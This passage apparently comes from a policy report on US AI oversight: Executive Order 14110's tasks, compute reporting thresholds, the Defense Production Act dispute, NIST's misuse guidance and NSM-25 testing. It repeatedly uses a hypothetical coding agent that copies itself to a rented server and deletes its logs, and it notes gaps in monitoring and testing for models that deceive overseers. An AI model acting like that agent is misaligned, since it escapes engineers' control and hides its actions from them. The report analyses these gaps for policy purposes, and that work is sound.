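| Cyber | Proposed rule on reporting foreign customers who train large models | Commerce | 90 days |
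| Cyber | Proposed rule on identifying resellers' foreign customers | Commerce | 180 days |
| Cyber | Assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure | Agencies overseeing infrastructure | 90 days, then yearly |
| Cyber | Report on AI-related cybersecurity in finance | Treasury | 150 days |
| Cyber | Pilot projects using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities | Defense and Homeland Security | 180 days |
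| Both | Guidance and benchmarks for evaluating harmful capabilities | NIST | 270 days |
| Both | Guidelines for security reviews before releasing federal data | Chief Data Officer Council | 270 days |
| Evading control | None | None | None |

The table lists eight tasks on CBRN weapons, five on cyberattacks, two on both and none on evading human control. Someone else could reasonably reach slightly different totals because some tasks had a broader scope. For instance, the Energy Department's tools also had to cover threats to infrastructure and energy security, and the infrastructure assessments had to consider critical failures as well as attacks. Classifying these tasks differently would not change the finding that none addressed evading human control. The table covers only what Biden asked for and does not show what agencies produced.

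### The work on CBRN weapons

The Department of Homeland Security had the broadest of these assignments. It had to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and to consider how AI could help counter such threats. For this work it had to consult the Energy Department's experts, AI companies, academics and outside evaluators. Its report to the president had to identify the types of model that might pose CBRN risks and recommend ways to regulate or oversee their training, deployment, publication or use, including requirements for safety evaluations.

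The Energy Department had the more technical job of developing AI evaluation tools and guardrails. Both had to address at least nuclear, biological and chemical threats, nuclear proliferation, critical infrastructure and energy security. The tools also had to work on "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do, so that the next generation of models would not immediately make them obsolete. They were meant to measure a model's capability to "generate outputs" that may represent a threat. This wording is better suited to a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon than to an agent that does harmful things by itself.

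Biological weapons received the most attention. In the CNAS annotations, Bill Drexel connected this with testimony that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave to a Senate committee in July 2023. Amodei said that a straightforward extrapolation from existing systems suggested AI could greatly accelerate bioweapons work within two or three years. The order gave the Defense Department 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The study had to cover:

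- how AI can increase biosecurity risks, particularly models trained on biological data, and how to reduce those risks;
- the security implications of training models on data that the government holds or pays for, especially on pathogens;
- how AI can itself improve biosecurity;
- any other concerns about AI and synthetic biology that the department considered relevant.

The four tasks on screening deal with a physical step in making a biological weapon, obtaining the genetic material. Suppliers make DNA and other genetic material to the sequence a laboratory specifies. Biden wanted them to compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, check the customer and report anything suspicious to the authorities. The White House science office had to set the criteria, and NIST had to work with industry on specifications and on secure management of the lists. Homeland Security then had to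 test how well the screening worked and report each year.

The order directed agencies that fund life-sciences research to require, as a condition of funding, that grant holders buy from suppliers following the framework. It did not require suppliers to screen, and laboratories without federal funding could still buy from other suppliers.

Understanding AI considered the screening of synthetic nucleic acid orders one of the most sensible proposals in the order. It argued that preventing powerful AI from spreading was hopeless, and that it made more sense to limit the damage people could do with it in the physical world. Screening also guards against AI agents, which is easy to miss when it is classed as a measure against misuse. A supplier that refuses to make dangerous sequences will do so whether a terrorist or an AI agent placed the order. Checks on the customer are weaker protection,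 because an agent might be using a legitimate laboratory's account.

### The work on cyberattacks

The two rules for cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, grew out of an order Trump signed on 19 January 2021 on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. Covington noted that Trump's order had already required the Commerce Department to write substantially similar rules, and that the department had issued an advance notice but gone no further. Biden's order revived the work and added AI training to it, citing as legal authority an emergency over malicious cyber activity that dated from 2015.

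One rule would require American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that might be useful for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to supply the same information. The other rule would require resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer who opened an account, and to keep records of names, addresses, payment details and the IP addresses used for access. CNAS's Tim Fist estimated that American firms had at least 70% of the cloud market, so the rules could reach many foreign AI developers. Fist also pointed out that the reporting rule applied at first only to training on very large computing clusters, so a foreign developer could avoid it by using a smaller cluster for longer.

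Identity checks of this kind could also hinder a self-replicating agent. METR's account of autonomous replication includes renting a server, and an agent without valid documents might fail at that step. But Biden aimed the rule only at foreign people who bought through foreign resellers. An agent using an American company's own account would not have faced these checks.

The pilot projects used AI for cyber defence. The Defense Department had to test AI tools, such as large language models, for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in national security systems, and Homeland Security had to do the same for other government systems. Both had to report after 270 days on the vulnerabilities found and fixed. The projects did not include checking whether the tools behaved as intended, although a tool that did not could do considerable damage if it had permission to change critical software.

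Only the infrastructure assessments, among the cyber tasks, clearly included accidents. Agencies had to consider how deploying AI might make power grids, water supplies and similar systems more vulnerable to "critical failures" as well as to physical attacks and cyberattacks. Michael Depp, also of CNAS, called this combination of measures a good template for specific AI risks because it prepared defences both inside and outside the AI systems.

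### No task on evading human control

The phrase "human control" appears only once in the order, in the third example. No department had to measure whether models can deceive their overseers, study how often they do, or propose a way to prevent it.

A few other passages come close. The interim test list covered self-replication, but the duty fell on companies, which had to report any such tests they had run. The guidelines on releasing federal data had to address whether the data could help someone develop "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities". There, "autonomous" describes a weapon that somebody builds on purpose, and the reviews that followed had to address only CBRN risks. The budget office had to recommend safeguards against "deceptive outputs" from generative AI in government. The phrase would cover a chatbot that misled a member of the public and might cover one that misled its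 supervisors, but the rest of the list, which includes discriminatory and inflammatory outputs, suggests that the drafters had ordinary content problems in mind.

The third example still had some effect because it helped determine which models the order's general provisions covered. A model whose only dangerous ability was deceiving its overseers could still be a dual-use foundation model. NIST's safety guidelines for such models would then apply to it, and the reporting duty could too. The model would also fall within the scope of a public consultation that NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, ran on models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA recommended that the government set criteria for which dual-use foundation models should be tested before their weights become widely available. But an agency could complete each of these tasks without examining deception.

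One possible explanation is that Biden gave work to departments that already knew how to do it. The Energy Department has nuclear laboratories and Homeland Security has a cybersecurity agency, while in October 2023 no federal body specialised in AI systems that resist control. Another is the view, stated in the order's opening section, that AI reflects the data behind it and the principles of the people who build and use it. If that were reliably true, dealing with people would remove most of the danger. Mowshowitz replied that they would be a lot less worried if it were.

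Understanding AI noted that the order had "much less to say" about this threat than about the others, and offered a different reason. It argued that a system able to deceive people in ordinary use might also deceive its testers, so it was unclear how much federal action could help. This is a difficulty for any rule that relies on a model passing a test. It is a weaker reason for assigning no work at all, because how to test for deception can itself be studied. Biden had the Defense Department commission a study of biosecurity risks, which were also uncertain, and he could have ordered a similar study of deceptive models.

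## The computing threshold and the duty to report

Executive Order 14110 also created work for AI companies. In section 4.2, Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of "potential dual-use foundation models" and from owners of very large computing clusters, groups of linked machines that can share one training run. Under the text in the Federal Register, a company that was developing such a model, or showed an intent to, had to tell the government about:

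- its current and planned training work, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, and any measures the company had taken to make the model safer.

A cluster's owner had to report only its existence, location and computing power. This part of the duty applied to individuals and other organisations as well as companies. The reports went to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

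Companies did not need government approval to release a model. Section 4.2 sets no minimum test result, so a company could comply by reporting a bad one. However, the White House adviser Ben Buchanan said that officials wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies needed to meet that bar (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

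### The thresholds

Commerce had to decide which models and clusters were large enough to report, and to keep its criteria up to date. Until it did so, the thresholds in the order applied. The rule that the bureau proposed in September 2024, published in the Federal Register (2024), kept the main figures and changed some details:

| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
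| Any model | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Same figure, in a separate survey |
| Speed of a cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, without sparsity |
| Network linking the cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second, in a single data centre | Over 300 gigabits per second, with no single-site condition |

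An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Sparsity is a way of speeding up the arithmetic by skipping zeros. The threshold for a model is the total number of operations used to train it, while the threshold for a cluster is the number of operations it can perform per second.

Engineers commonly estimate the total number of operations in training as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter. The proposed rule also counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

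By this formula, training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 38% of the threshold, so it would not trigger a report. Training the same model would reach the threshold at about 41 trillion tokens.

A cluster running at its theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second would reach 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. At 40% of that speed, which is closer to what real training achieves, it would take about 29 days. At full speed, the same cluster could pass the lower threshold for biological models in under 17 minutes, so the developer of such a model might have to report even without owning a reportable cluster.

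Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's alert to its clients, put the cluster threshold at around 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The speed it used for each chip appears to include sparsity, so the number would be about twice as high under the proposed rule. The alert also cites a Time report that officials had set the model threshold above existing models but expected the next generation to cross it. The threshold was about 318 times the computing power used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Morrison Foerster expected some companies to build models and clusters just under the limits, as Nvidia had designed chips to fall below an export restriction.

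### The interim test list

Companies were supposed to report the results of red-teaming based on NIST guidance, which did not yet exist. Until NIST issued it, they had to include the results of any tests they had run on four subjects. These resemble the voluntary commitments of July 2023 more closely than the order's own definition of a dual-use foundation model:

| Interim test list | July 2023 commitments | Examples in the order's definition |
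|---|---|---|
| Making biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use | Biological, chemical and radiological risks | CBRN weapons |
| Discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits | Cyber capabilities | Powerful cyberattacks |
| Using software or tools to influence real or virtual events | Effects of connecting a model to tools and equipment | None |
| "The possibility for self-replication or propagation" | Self-replication | None |
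| None | Harm to society | None |
| None | None | Evading human control or oversight |

The item on biological weapons is plainly about misuse, since it names the people who might use them. The item on software covers finding flaws and writing programs to exploit them. The third item is the vaguest, but given its counterpart in the commitments, it probably refers to what a model can do once it has access to other programs and physical equipment. The hypothetical coding agent influenced real events in this sense when it rented a server without being asked.

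The item on self-replication, like its counterpart in the commitments, does not mention a person and mainly concerns capability. A company that had run a test like METR's would have had to report the result.

The list omitted evasion of human control, although this was one of the order's three examples of what makes a model dangerous. A company that had tested whether its model would deceive its overseers did not have to report the results under any of the four items, but it could do so voluntarily because the list was a minimum.

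The interim list covered "any red-team testing that the company has conducted". It did not require companies to run tests, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report on it. Once NIST issued its guidance, companies would have to report "any developed dual-use foundation model's performance" in tests based on that guidance, which could mean that every such model had to be tested this way. In a letter, twenty state attorneys general read section 4.2 as a duty to test. Chilson (2024) quoted the letter to a House subcommittee in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*.

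### The survey and the proposed rule

The bureau sent its first questions on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, in a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for their tests, as Boak reported, so the bureau might have struggled to compare results across companies.

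The rule proposed in September would have required companies to report every quarter. For example, a company that planned in April to start a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations in August would have to email the bureau by 15 April, because each quarterly notice covered the following six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. If it planned no more large training runs, it would still have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters.

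The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 well-resourced technology companies exceeded the thresholds. The estimate could be as low as zero because the threshold was higher than the computing power behind "all or virtually all models in use". The bureau expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours per company if 15 companies had to report.

Some commenters on the proposal wanted less frequent reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for one a year. Anthropic asked for two a year, with more time to answer questions, according to Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. By contrast, the think tank IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended a voluntary channel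 through which company staff and outsiders could also report, which might have brought in warnings about a model's behaviour that did not appear in any formal test result.

### Computing power as the trigger

Under the proposed rule, a company would have had to notify the bureau if it carried out or planned "any AI model training run" above 10²⁶ operations, or if it obtained a large enough cluster. The training-run requirement would have applied even if the model was neither dangerous nor a dual-use foundation model. For example, a company training a model above the threshold only to forecast the weather would have had to send a notice and answer questions.

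The definition of a dual-use foundation model, with its examples of weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of control, affected what the bureau asked at the next stage but not who had to answer. The bureau's questions had to cover the training, weights, red-teaming and safety of models that met the definition.

The order itself was less clear on this point. Morrison Foerster noted that the order's thresholds applied to "any model", while companies had to disclose information only about dual-use foundation models. The firm reasoned that any model above the threshold would necessarily meet the definition.

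Computing power is a practical basis for the threshold because a company knows roughly how much a training run will need before it starts. Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists, so a duty to report plans six months ahead cannot depend on test results.

The threshold can miss small models that are dangerous. By the same formula, a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B, from Palisade's demonstration, would need more than 600 trillion training tokens to reach it. An American company could train a model of that size without notifying the bureau, unless it also held a large cluster. The bureau could then ask about its smaller models as well. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, also objected to the reliance on computing thresholds.

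### Why the bureau wanted the reports

The bureau connected all its reasons for requiring reports to the industries that supply national defence. It wanted to know whether those industries would have enough advanced models to build into military equipment, whether the models were reliable and whether attackers could disable or manipulate them. It also wanted to prepare for what adversaries might do with such models.

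The bureau treated unpredictable behaviour as a matter of reliability. It warned that products containing these models "may operate in unpredictable or unreliable ways, potentially resulting in dangerous accidents", which would make them hard to use where the margin for error is small. It therefore wanted to know how companies trained their models to respond to different inputs and how they had tested them.

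This approach treats a model as a component that might fail, like an aircraft sensor. The concern is reasonable, but a reliability test mainly checks whether a system does its job. A coding agent might well pass if it finished its work on time and then deleted the logs of what else it had done.

The order listed self-replication without specifying who might cause it, but the notice treats it as one of several abilities that an enemy might exploit. The notice describes foreign adversaries and non-state actors using models to threaten national defence, then repeats the interim test list as part of the information the government needs to prepare for this. The proposed responses are investment in the defence industry, work to counteract the dangerous abilities, and safeguards against theft or misuse. Of these, the work to counteract dangerous abilities would also help against a model that spread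 by itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's public announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), gives two examples of the dangerous abilities that companies test for: helping with cyberattacks and making it easier for non-experts to develop CBRN weapons. It leaves out self-replication and describes the risk of misuse as coming from "foreign adversaries or non-state actors".

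The bureau was relying on the Defense Production Act, so it had to show why each kind of information mattered to defence, which probably explains much of this framing. It could still ask whether a model had misled its testers. The proposed rule repeats the order's three examples and its broad definition of red-teaming, and it says the bureau's questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. However, the rule did not require officials to ask about deception.

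### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information from any person "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the act. This includes information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Congress has widened the act's definition of national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

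Republicans in Congress were questioning Biden's use of the act by December 2023. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reports that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a House committee, called it inconsistent because Biden had not also used the act to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production.

Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, made a fuller legal case in March 2024. He argued that the Defense Production Act is meant to promote production, and that presidents typically use it to prioritise government contracts or pay for new productive capacity. Section 4.2 did neither, he said, and might discourage production by adding requirements for the largest models. It also required confidential information from companies that might have no government contracts.

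Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, replied that nothing in the act limits it to increasing defence production. Presidents of both parties had used it for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis and blocking Chinese purchases of American semiconductor companies. These cases show how broad the act is, but neither involved a continuing demand for information.

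Critics also objected that the reporting requirement had no end date. Chilson called the act an emergency power and saw no emergency, since AI had developed over decades and the United States already led the field. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, a subcommittee member from South Carolina argued at the same hearing that if AI was an emergency, it was not a temporary one, so the new powers had "no logical sunset". Bullock found nothing in the act to prevent a continuous survey, but acknowledged that the government had mostly used section 705 for studies with a clear end, such as a 1994 assessment of the AI industry.

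Chilson also argued that the decision belonged to Congress, which had 78 AI bills before it. Biden's allies, however, praised him for writing rules while lawmakers failed to act, according to The Washington Times (2024).

Bullock has the better case on the wording of the statute, because section 705 gives the president wide discretion and does not mention an emergency. Chilson's objections are more persuasive as reasons for Congress to write a specific law, which Bullock also thought would be ideal. Bullock expected no lawsuit soon. Probably only a company subject to the rule could bring one, and none of the leading developers that commented had opposed mandatory reporting in principle. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, did ask the bureau to withdraw the rule.

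### What became of the reports and the rule

The act that let the bureau demand the information also forbids officials to publish the answers unless the president determines that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence. The September 2024 notice confirms that the survey took place, but does not give the number of companies that answered or describe their results. It therefore does not show whether any company reported a test for self-replication.

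The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, when the AGORA database of AI laws collected the copy summarised in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Two months later Trump rescinded the order that had called for the rule, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version.

The power to demand information comes from the act, so it did not end with the order. But most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, and those parts lapsed from October to November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), published in August, gives the next expiry date as 30 September 2026. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill that would extend the act to 2031. The maximum fine for refusing to provide information is $10,000, a small sum for a company that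 can afford a reportable training run. The bill would raise it to $100,000.

Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that by 18 September the Defense Production Act's expiry date had moved to December, and that Trump thought the act and other existing laws already let the government rein in AI threats. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that the voluntary pre-release assessments in Trump's June 2026 order can last up to 30 days. A Lawfare article on whether a president could make such vetting compulsory identified three laws that might allow it, but quickly dismissed all except the Defense Production Act.

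## NIST's guidance on managing misuse

On 26 July 2024, NIST's AI Safety Institute (AISI) met Executive Order 14110's deadline for guidelines on testing AI models by releasing a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST, 2024), usually known as NIST AI 800-1. The draft gives developers voluntary advice about only the risk that people will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm. A much longer second draft with the same title (NIST, 2025) came out on 15 January 2025.

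### One threat profile, step by step

The method starts with threat profiles, which describe how someone might use a model to do harm. In the July draft, each profile combines a malicious actor, a model capability and a harmful task. In January NIST added a fourth element, how the task would lead to harm.

Suppose a developer is worried about a gang that uses ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The gang might use a new model to research its targets. Under the January draft, the developer would take this profile through seven objectives:

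1. Identify the risk. Before training the model, the developer looks at how people have misused similar ones, predicts what the new one will be able to do and writes the profile. It then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.
2. Plan. The developer decides which safeguards a model with these abilities will need, and what to do if they prove inadequate.
3. Protect the model. If the gang could steal the weights, it could also remove the safeguards. Where that risk is too high, the developer should change or halt its work until security improves.
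4. Measure. Testers try the model on tasks such as researching a target, using the tools and extra training that a capable criminal might add. A red team with resources like the gang's tries to get past the safeguards.
5. Mitigate. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, adds software to detect and block them, and estimates the remaining risk. If the risk is still too high, it limits or delays the release.
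6. Monitor. After release, the developer watches for misuse, restricts the accounts responsible and rewards outsiders who report weaknesses.
7. Disclose. The developer publishes its methods and results, and shares confirmed incidents with other companies and incident databases.

The estimates concern marginal risk, which is the harm a model enables beyond what criminals can already do with other tools. NIST gives an example for cyberattacks. If a model automates a task that takes 20% of the time needed for an attack, each attack takes 80% as long, so a gang can carry out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. The marginal risk is then 0.25 times the existing harm. If such gangs already caused $400 million of damage a year, the model would add $100 million.

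NIST warns that the real relationship is unlikely to be this simple. The extra targets may be harder to break into, which would lower the figure, while cheaper attacks may attract more criminals, which would raise it.

### An agent with no malicious user

The hypothetical coding agent, which copied itself to a rented server and deleted the logs, does not fit the first step. Its developer could identify the capability (self-replication) and the harm (engineers can no longer stop the agent). But a profile also requires a malicious actor and a malicious task, and the only person involved was an engineer who wanted a program to run faster.

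A determined developer could list the agent as its own threat actor, but the agent doesn't fit the January glossary's definition of actors as those "who might use the model to cause this type of harm", because a model does not use itself. The later steps would not help much. Training the agent to refuse harmful requests would make no difference, because nobody asked it to copy itself. Monitoring for misuse might not flag the engineer's account, because the engineer did nothing wrong.

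The tests would also leave the main question unanswered, because they measure a model's capability and not its propensity. In both drafts, NIST tells developers to get the best performance they can out of a model, but the testing practices include no check of what it does unasked. Both glossaries repeat the order's broad definition of red-teaming, but the red-teaming practice covers only whether threat actors could get around a model's safeguards.

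NIST gives more attention to autonomy in the January draft, but treats it as a feature of misuse. For example, it suggests that developers consider cases in which an agent carries out part of an attack "with little human oversight". The human here is the attacker, who has chosen to leave the agent alone. NIST also notes that several of the costliest cyberattacks involved worms, programs that spread by copying themselves, and suggests that worms may be an important misuse scenario.

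A developer could therefore test for self-replication under 800-1, provided the profile named somebody who might release a worm on purpose. The result would be just as informative about the coding agent, but the resulting safeguards would mostly be designed to stop the attacker.

Some of NIST's recommended measures would also work against an AI agent acting on its own. Limits on moving large amounts of data out of a company's network would hinder both a thief and a model copying its own weights. NIST also suggests releasing models in stages and being ready to withdraw them, and neither measure depends on whether a person or the model caused the problem.

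### What changed between the drafts

Both drafts quote the order's full definition of a dual-use foundation model, including its third example, the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. In the July introduction, NIST also gives its own list of ways people can misuse models, one of which is that models will "aid deception and obfuscation".

This wording changes the meaning of the third example, in which the model itself could be the one evading human control. NIST kept the reference to deception, dropped the reference to human control, and listed the result among things that people do with models. The new wording would cover a fraudster who used a model to deceive a bank, but not a model that deceived its own developers, unless somebody had told it to.

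The introduction's mention of deception had little effect even within the July draft. NIST listed CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and abusive sexual images among the known risks for developers to consider in their threat profiles, but not deception. In January, it removed the mention from the introduction.

| | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Forms of misuse in the introduction | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, deception and obfuscation, abusive sexual images | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, abusive sexual images |
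| Detailed appendices on particular risks | None | Chemical and biological misuse; cyber misuse |
| Limits on risk | Developer defines an unacceptable level for each profile | Developer matches safeguards to capabilities and considers its own risk tolerance |
| If safeguards are not enough | Change the plan or do not develop the model | Change the plan, if necessary by delaying development |
| Accidental harms | Excluded in an endnote | Excluded in a footnote |

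The two new appendices cover the subjects of the order's first two examples, except radiological and nuclear weapons. No appendix covers the third example. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the announcement of the second draft, attributes the improvements partly to comments from more than 70 experts, but does not explain why the reference to deception disappeared.

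In both drafts, NIST says in the same sentence that the document "does not cover risks from accidental AI harms to public safety". In January it moved that sentence from the endnotes to the page on scope. Neither draft defines "accidental", so it is unclear whether NIST explicitly excluded harm that an agent causes on its own initiative. Such harm is outside the document's scope either way, because the document is about deliberate misuse.

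One passage in the January draft goes slightly beyond that scope. In the appendix on chemical and biological risks, NIST says developers may also consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise. People would still be causing these accidents with a model's help, so the passage does not cover the coding agent.

Both drafts cover a model whose only dangerous ability is evading its overseers, but their guidance addresses that ability only to the extent that a malicious person might exploit it.

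### Requests for a companion document

Several groups asked NIST to address risks beyond misuse. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) accepts that the July draft achieved its aim, but calls misalignment an "equally important" concern. The centre, an advocacy group, asked NIST either to expand the guidelines or to write similar ones on misalignment. The centre's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) calls the focus on misuse appropriate but again asks for more, proposing a "complementary document" on technical risks such as misalignment and loss of control.

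The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, also looked forward to guidance on accidents and misalignment. MIRI (2024) added that these risks are hard to separate from misuse, because malicious people may be careless. They might use a powerful model to speed up unsafe AI development. A threat profile would cover the harm such people intended, but could easily miss any unintended harm.

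Other comments would have made 800-1 more useful against autonomous misbehaviour without changing its subject. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a response to the July draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) wanted the guidance to include advice on monitoring AI agents. An agent can change its surroundings in ways its written output does not reveal, and several agents may together do something that no single agent's output shows. The researchers suggested monitoring the effects of agents' actions and having agents identify themselves to the people and programs they deal with.

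They presented these measures as ways to detect misuse, but monitoring the effects would also have exposed the coding agent's new server after the agent had deleted its logs. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) similarly asks NIST to address misuse that cascades through networks of agents.

Schuett and colleagues also recommended that developers of the most capable models prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. MIRI wanted independent assessors to review safety cases for the most severe risks. It also proposed numerical limits, such as at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that releasing a model would kill more than 1,000 people. Such a limit could apply equally to misuse and to a model that misbehaves by itself. But MIRI acknowledged that there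 was no good way to tell whether a developer had exceeded it.

METR, whose researchers had tested agents for self-replication, concentrated on the quality of the tests. It asked for more guidance on capability elicitation (getting a model to perform as well as it can) and on robust safeguards. In October 2024, it also urged the Commerce Department to refer to 800-1 in its proposed reporting rule (METR, 2024).

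If a final version of 800-1 had counted as NIST's guidance on red-teaming, its voluntary advice would have had more force. But it could also have narrowed what companies reported, because tests for misuse could have replaced the order's interim test list, which included self-replication.

### The case for a narrow document

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, defended the second draft's limited scope. It thought covering every type of risk in one document was impractical, and thanked AISI for stating the limits openly. It added that much of the advice is useful against other risks, because a developer that predicts problems, plans for them, tests thoroughly and monitors its models will catch more than misuse. However, it stressed that leaving a risk out of the guidance should not discourage developers from dealing with it. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry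 body for developers of advanced models, welcomed the focus on dual-use risks.

Developers can also ask how skilled a malicious actor is, what tools it already has and how much it would spend, and then give a red team similar resources. For cyberattacks, NIST could refer developers to existing catalogues of attackers' methods and to data on the cost of past attacks. There is much less evidence of this kind for misalignment.

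MIRI's criticism of the July draft strengthens the case for leaving misalignment out. MIRI doubted that developers could reliably follow much of the advice even for misuse, because tests of AI capabilities were too uncertain. It also feared that companies would use weak arguments to claim they had stayed within their risk limits, and that these arguments would become standard for misaligned systems, where they would be even less valid. A hurried chapter on misalignment might have encouraged companies to use such arguments.

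These are good reasons to keep misalignment out of 800-1, but not to leave it without any guidance, which neither MIRI nor the Center for Democracy & Technology suggested.

### Related guidance and the status of 800-1

For risks outside their scope, both drafts refer developers to NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework and its Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1. NIST issued the final profile on the same day as the first draft of 800-1, according to a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). In September, the Center for AI Policy and MIRI still requested guidance on misalignment, so they apparently did not think the profile had met the need.

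The Commerce Department's other main publication on dual-use models that summer was NTIA's report on those with widely available weights. According to Hogan Lovells' *NIST and NTIA publish key resources on AI risk management and safety*, NTIA recommended that the government monitor developments and not regulate for the time being. Waiting carries a particular risk with open models because, as NIST noted in the July draft, a developer can do very little to withdraw a model once its weights are widely available. This applies whether the model itself turns out to misbehave or criminals start using it.

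Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 five days after NIST published the second draft of 800-1, but NIST continued to accept comments until 15 March 2025. In December 2026, the list of updates on NIST's website included the second draft but no final version, so 800-1 appears to have remained a draft. The list also didn't include a companion document on misalignment or loss of control.

NIST has continued to publish on related subjects. NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics of model evaluations, and NIST AI 800-4 covers the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release. More recently, CAISSI, a NIST centre, issued a draft on evaluating "uplift", NIST's term in 800-1 for the help a model gives a person. Comments on the draft are due by 22 February 2027. NIST has also announced key practices for responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of "super intelligence". Such incidents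 need not involve a malicious user, so this guidance could apply to cases that 800-1 leaves out.

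## Government testing for autonomous behaviour, 2024 to early 2025

On 24 October 2024, three months after AISI released its first draft on managing misuse, Biden told the institute to test new AI models for autonomy, a risk outside that draft. Section 3.3 of the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25, 2024) required AISI to build a lasting capacity to lead voluntary, unclassified safety tests of frontier models (the most advanced of their time) before release. The tests had to cover "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy, and other risks as appropriate". Executive Order 14110 had assigned no federal work on AI systems that evade human control, so autonomy was new to presidential instructions on AI testing.

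Biden did not define "system autonomy", but a more specific instruction gives some idea of its meaning. Within 180 days, if companies cooperated, AISI had to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release. It had to assess their capabilities to:

- aid offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior";
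- automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities;
- give rise to other risks that AISI identified.

The wording about malicious behaviour could describe either misuse or autonomous misbehaviour. If a criminal tells an agent to blackmail a company and then leaves it alone, the agent is carrying out malicious behaviour autonomously. An agent that resorted to blackmail without being told to would also fit. The hypothetical coding agent that copied itself fits less well, because "malicious" doesn't naturally describe an attempt to finish a job on time.

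Everything on the list is a capability, so AISI could comply without measuring any model's propensities. But it was free to measure them, because the list ends with "other risks" and the memorandum's definition of AI safety includes preventing harm from "accidents, and unintended behavior", which would easily cover the coding agent.

### Who tested for what

Biden asked other departments to run classified tests alongside AISI's unclassified ones:

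| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests | Deadlines for classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AISI | National Security Agency | Capability within 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy | Energy | Capability within 120 days, first evaluations within 180 |
| Chemical and biological | AISI | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI to plan; Energy to run a pilot project | Plan within 210 days, pilot within 270 |
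| System autonomy | AISI | None | None |

The classified work was about misuse. The National Security Agency had to measure how far AI systems, "if misused", could speed up offensive cyber operations, and the chemical and biological tests concerned "deliberate" threats. The Energy Department, which had the most detailed instructions, had to complete its first nuclear evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model and test the model both as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning that might make it more dangerous.

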